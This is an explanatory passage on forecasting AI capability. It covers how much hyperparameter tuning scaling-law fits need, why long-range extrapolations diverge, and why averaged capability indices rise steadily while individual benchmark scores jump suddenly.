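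The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size.

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Still too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but poor forecasts |
| 256 | Accurate forecasts |

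Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, and at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. A team that tries four combinations has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. With so few trials, small models will tend to look worse than they are, which distorts the slope of the scaling curve. Trying hundreds of combinations is practical at 4 million parameters, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at that size.

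Long-range forecasts can be unreliable even with good tuning. When the researchers fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. The main cause was uncertainty about the floor, which is hard to estimate until the curve begins to flatten.

An invented example shows how quickly such errors grow. Let S be compute relative to the smallest model. One team fits the curve 1.0 + 2.0/S^0.2 and another fits 1.2 + 1.8/S^0.23. Both curves give a loss of 3.00 for the smallest model and 2.26 at ten times its compute, so no experiment in that range could distinguish them. At 10,000 times the compute, the first gives a loss of 1.32 and the second 1.42.

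Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two ways of placing the layers that keep a Transformer's internal signals at a steady size. When they let each design have its own floor, the older one appeared to do better at scales far beyond those they had tested, but when they assumed a shared floor, the newer one stayed ahead. They preferred the newer design, partly because it did better at the sizes they had measured.

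OpenAI correctly forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. Those models may have been large enough to show the loss curve flattening, but OpenAI published too little for anyone to check.

### Steady averages and surprising benchmarks

Forecasts of frontier capability have been more accurate when based on an average of many tests than on a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra).

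The first of these pages, with data up to December 2025, shows progress of about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending GPT-5's score at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual result. The trend has been steady for over two years, but before April 2024 progress was only about half as fast. Extending GPT-4's score at that earlier rate would have given about 153, which is too low by almost a year of progress at the current rate.

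Scores on individual benchmarks have been much less regular. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43, but those changes couldn't account for most of the rise.

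The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Nobody can check those dates yet. They also use a demanding definition, better performance than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so errors about benchmarks don't directly show how wrong the dates are.

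The S-shaped curve that Ruan's group used helps explain how an average over many benchmarks can rise steadily while the score on a single benchmark rises suddenly. If the curve's input increases at a constant rate, a score takes about as long to go from 0.3% to 5% as from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95%. On a benchmark with only 50 problems, 0.3% looks like zero and 5% is only two or three correct answers, so the steep part of the curve may be close by the time anyone sees clear progress. The average is smoother because benchmarks reach their steep parts at different times.

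None of these frontier trends isolates the effect of scale. The index rose 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI's pretraining loss seems to have changed little. The scores also reflect post-training, better data and more computation per answer. OpenAI based its forecasts for GPT-4 on smaller models trained in the same way, whereas the index covers models trained in different ways. Its steady rise depends on companies continuing to find improvements, from any source, at about the same rate.
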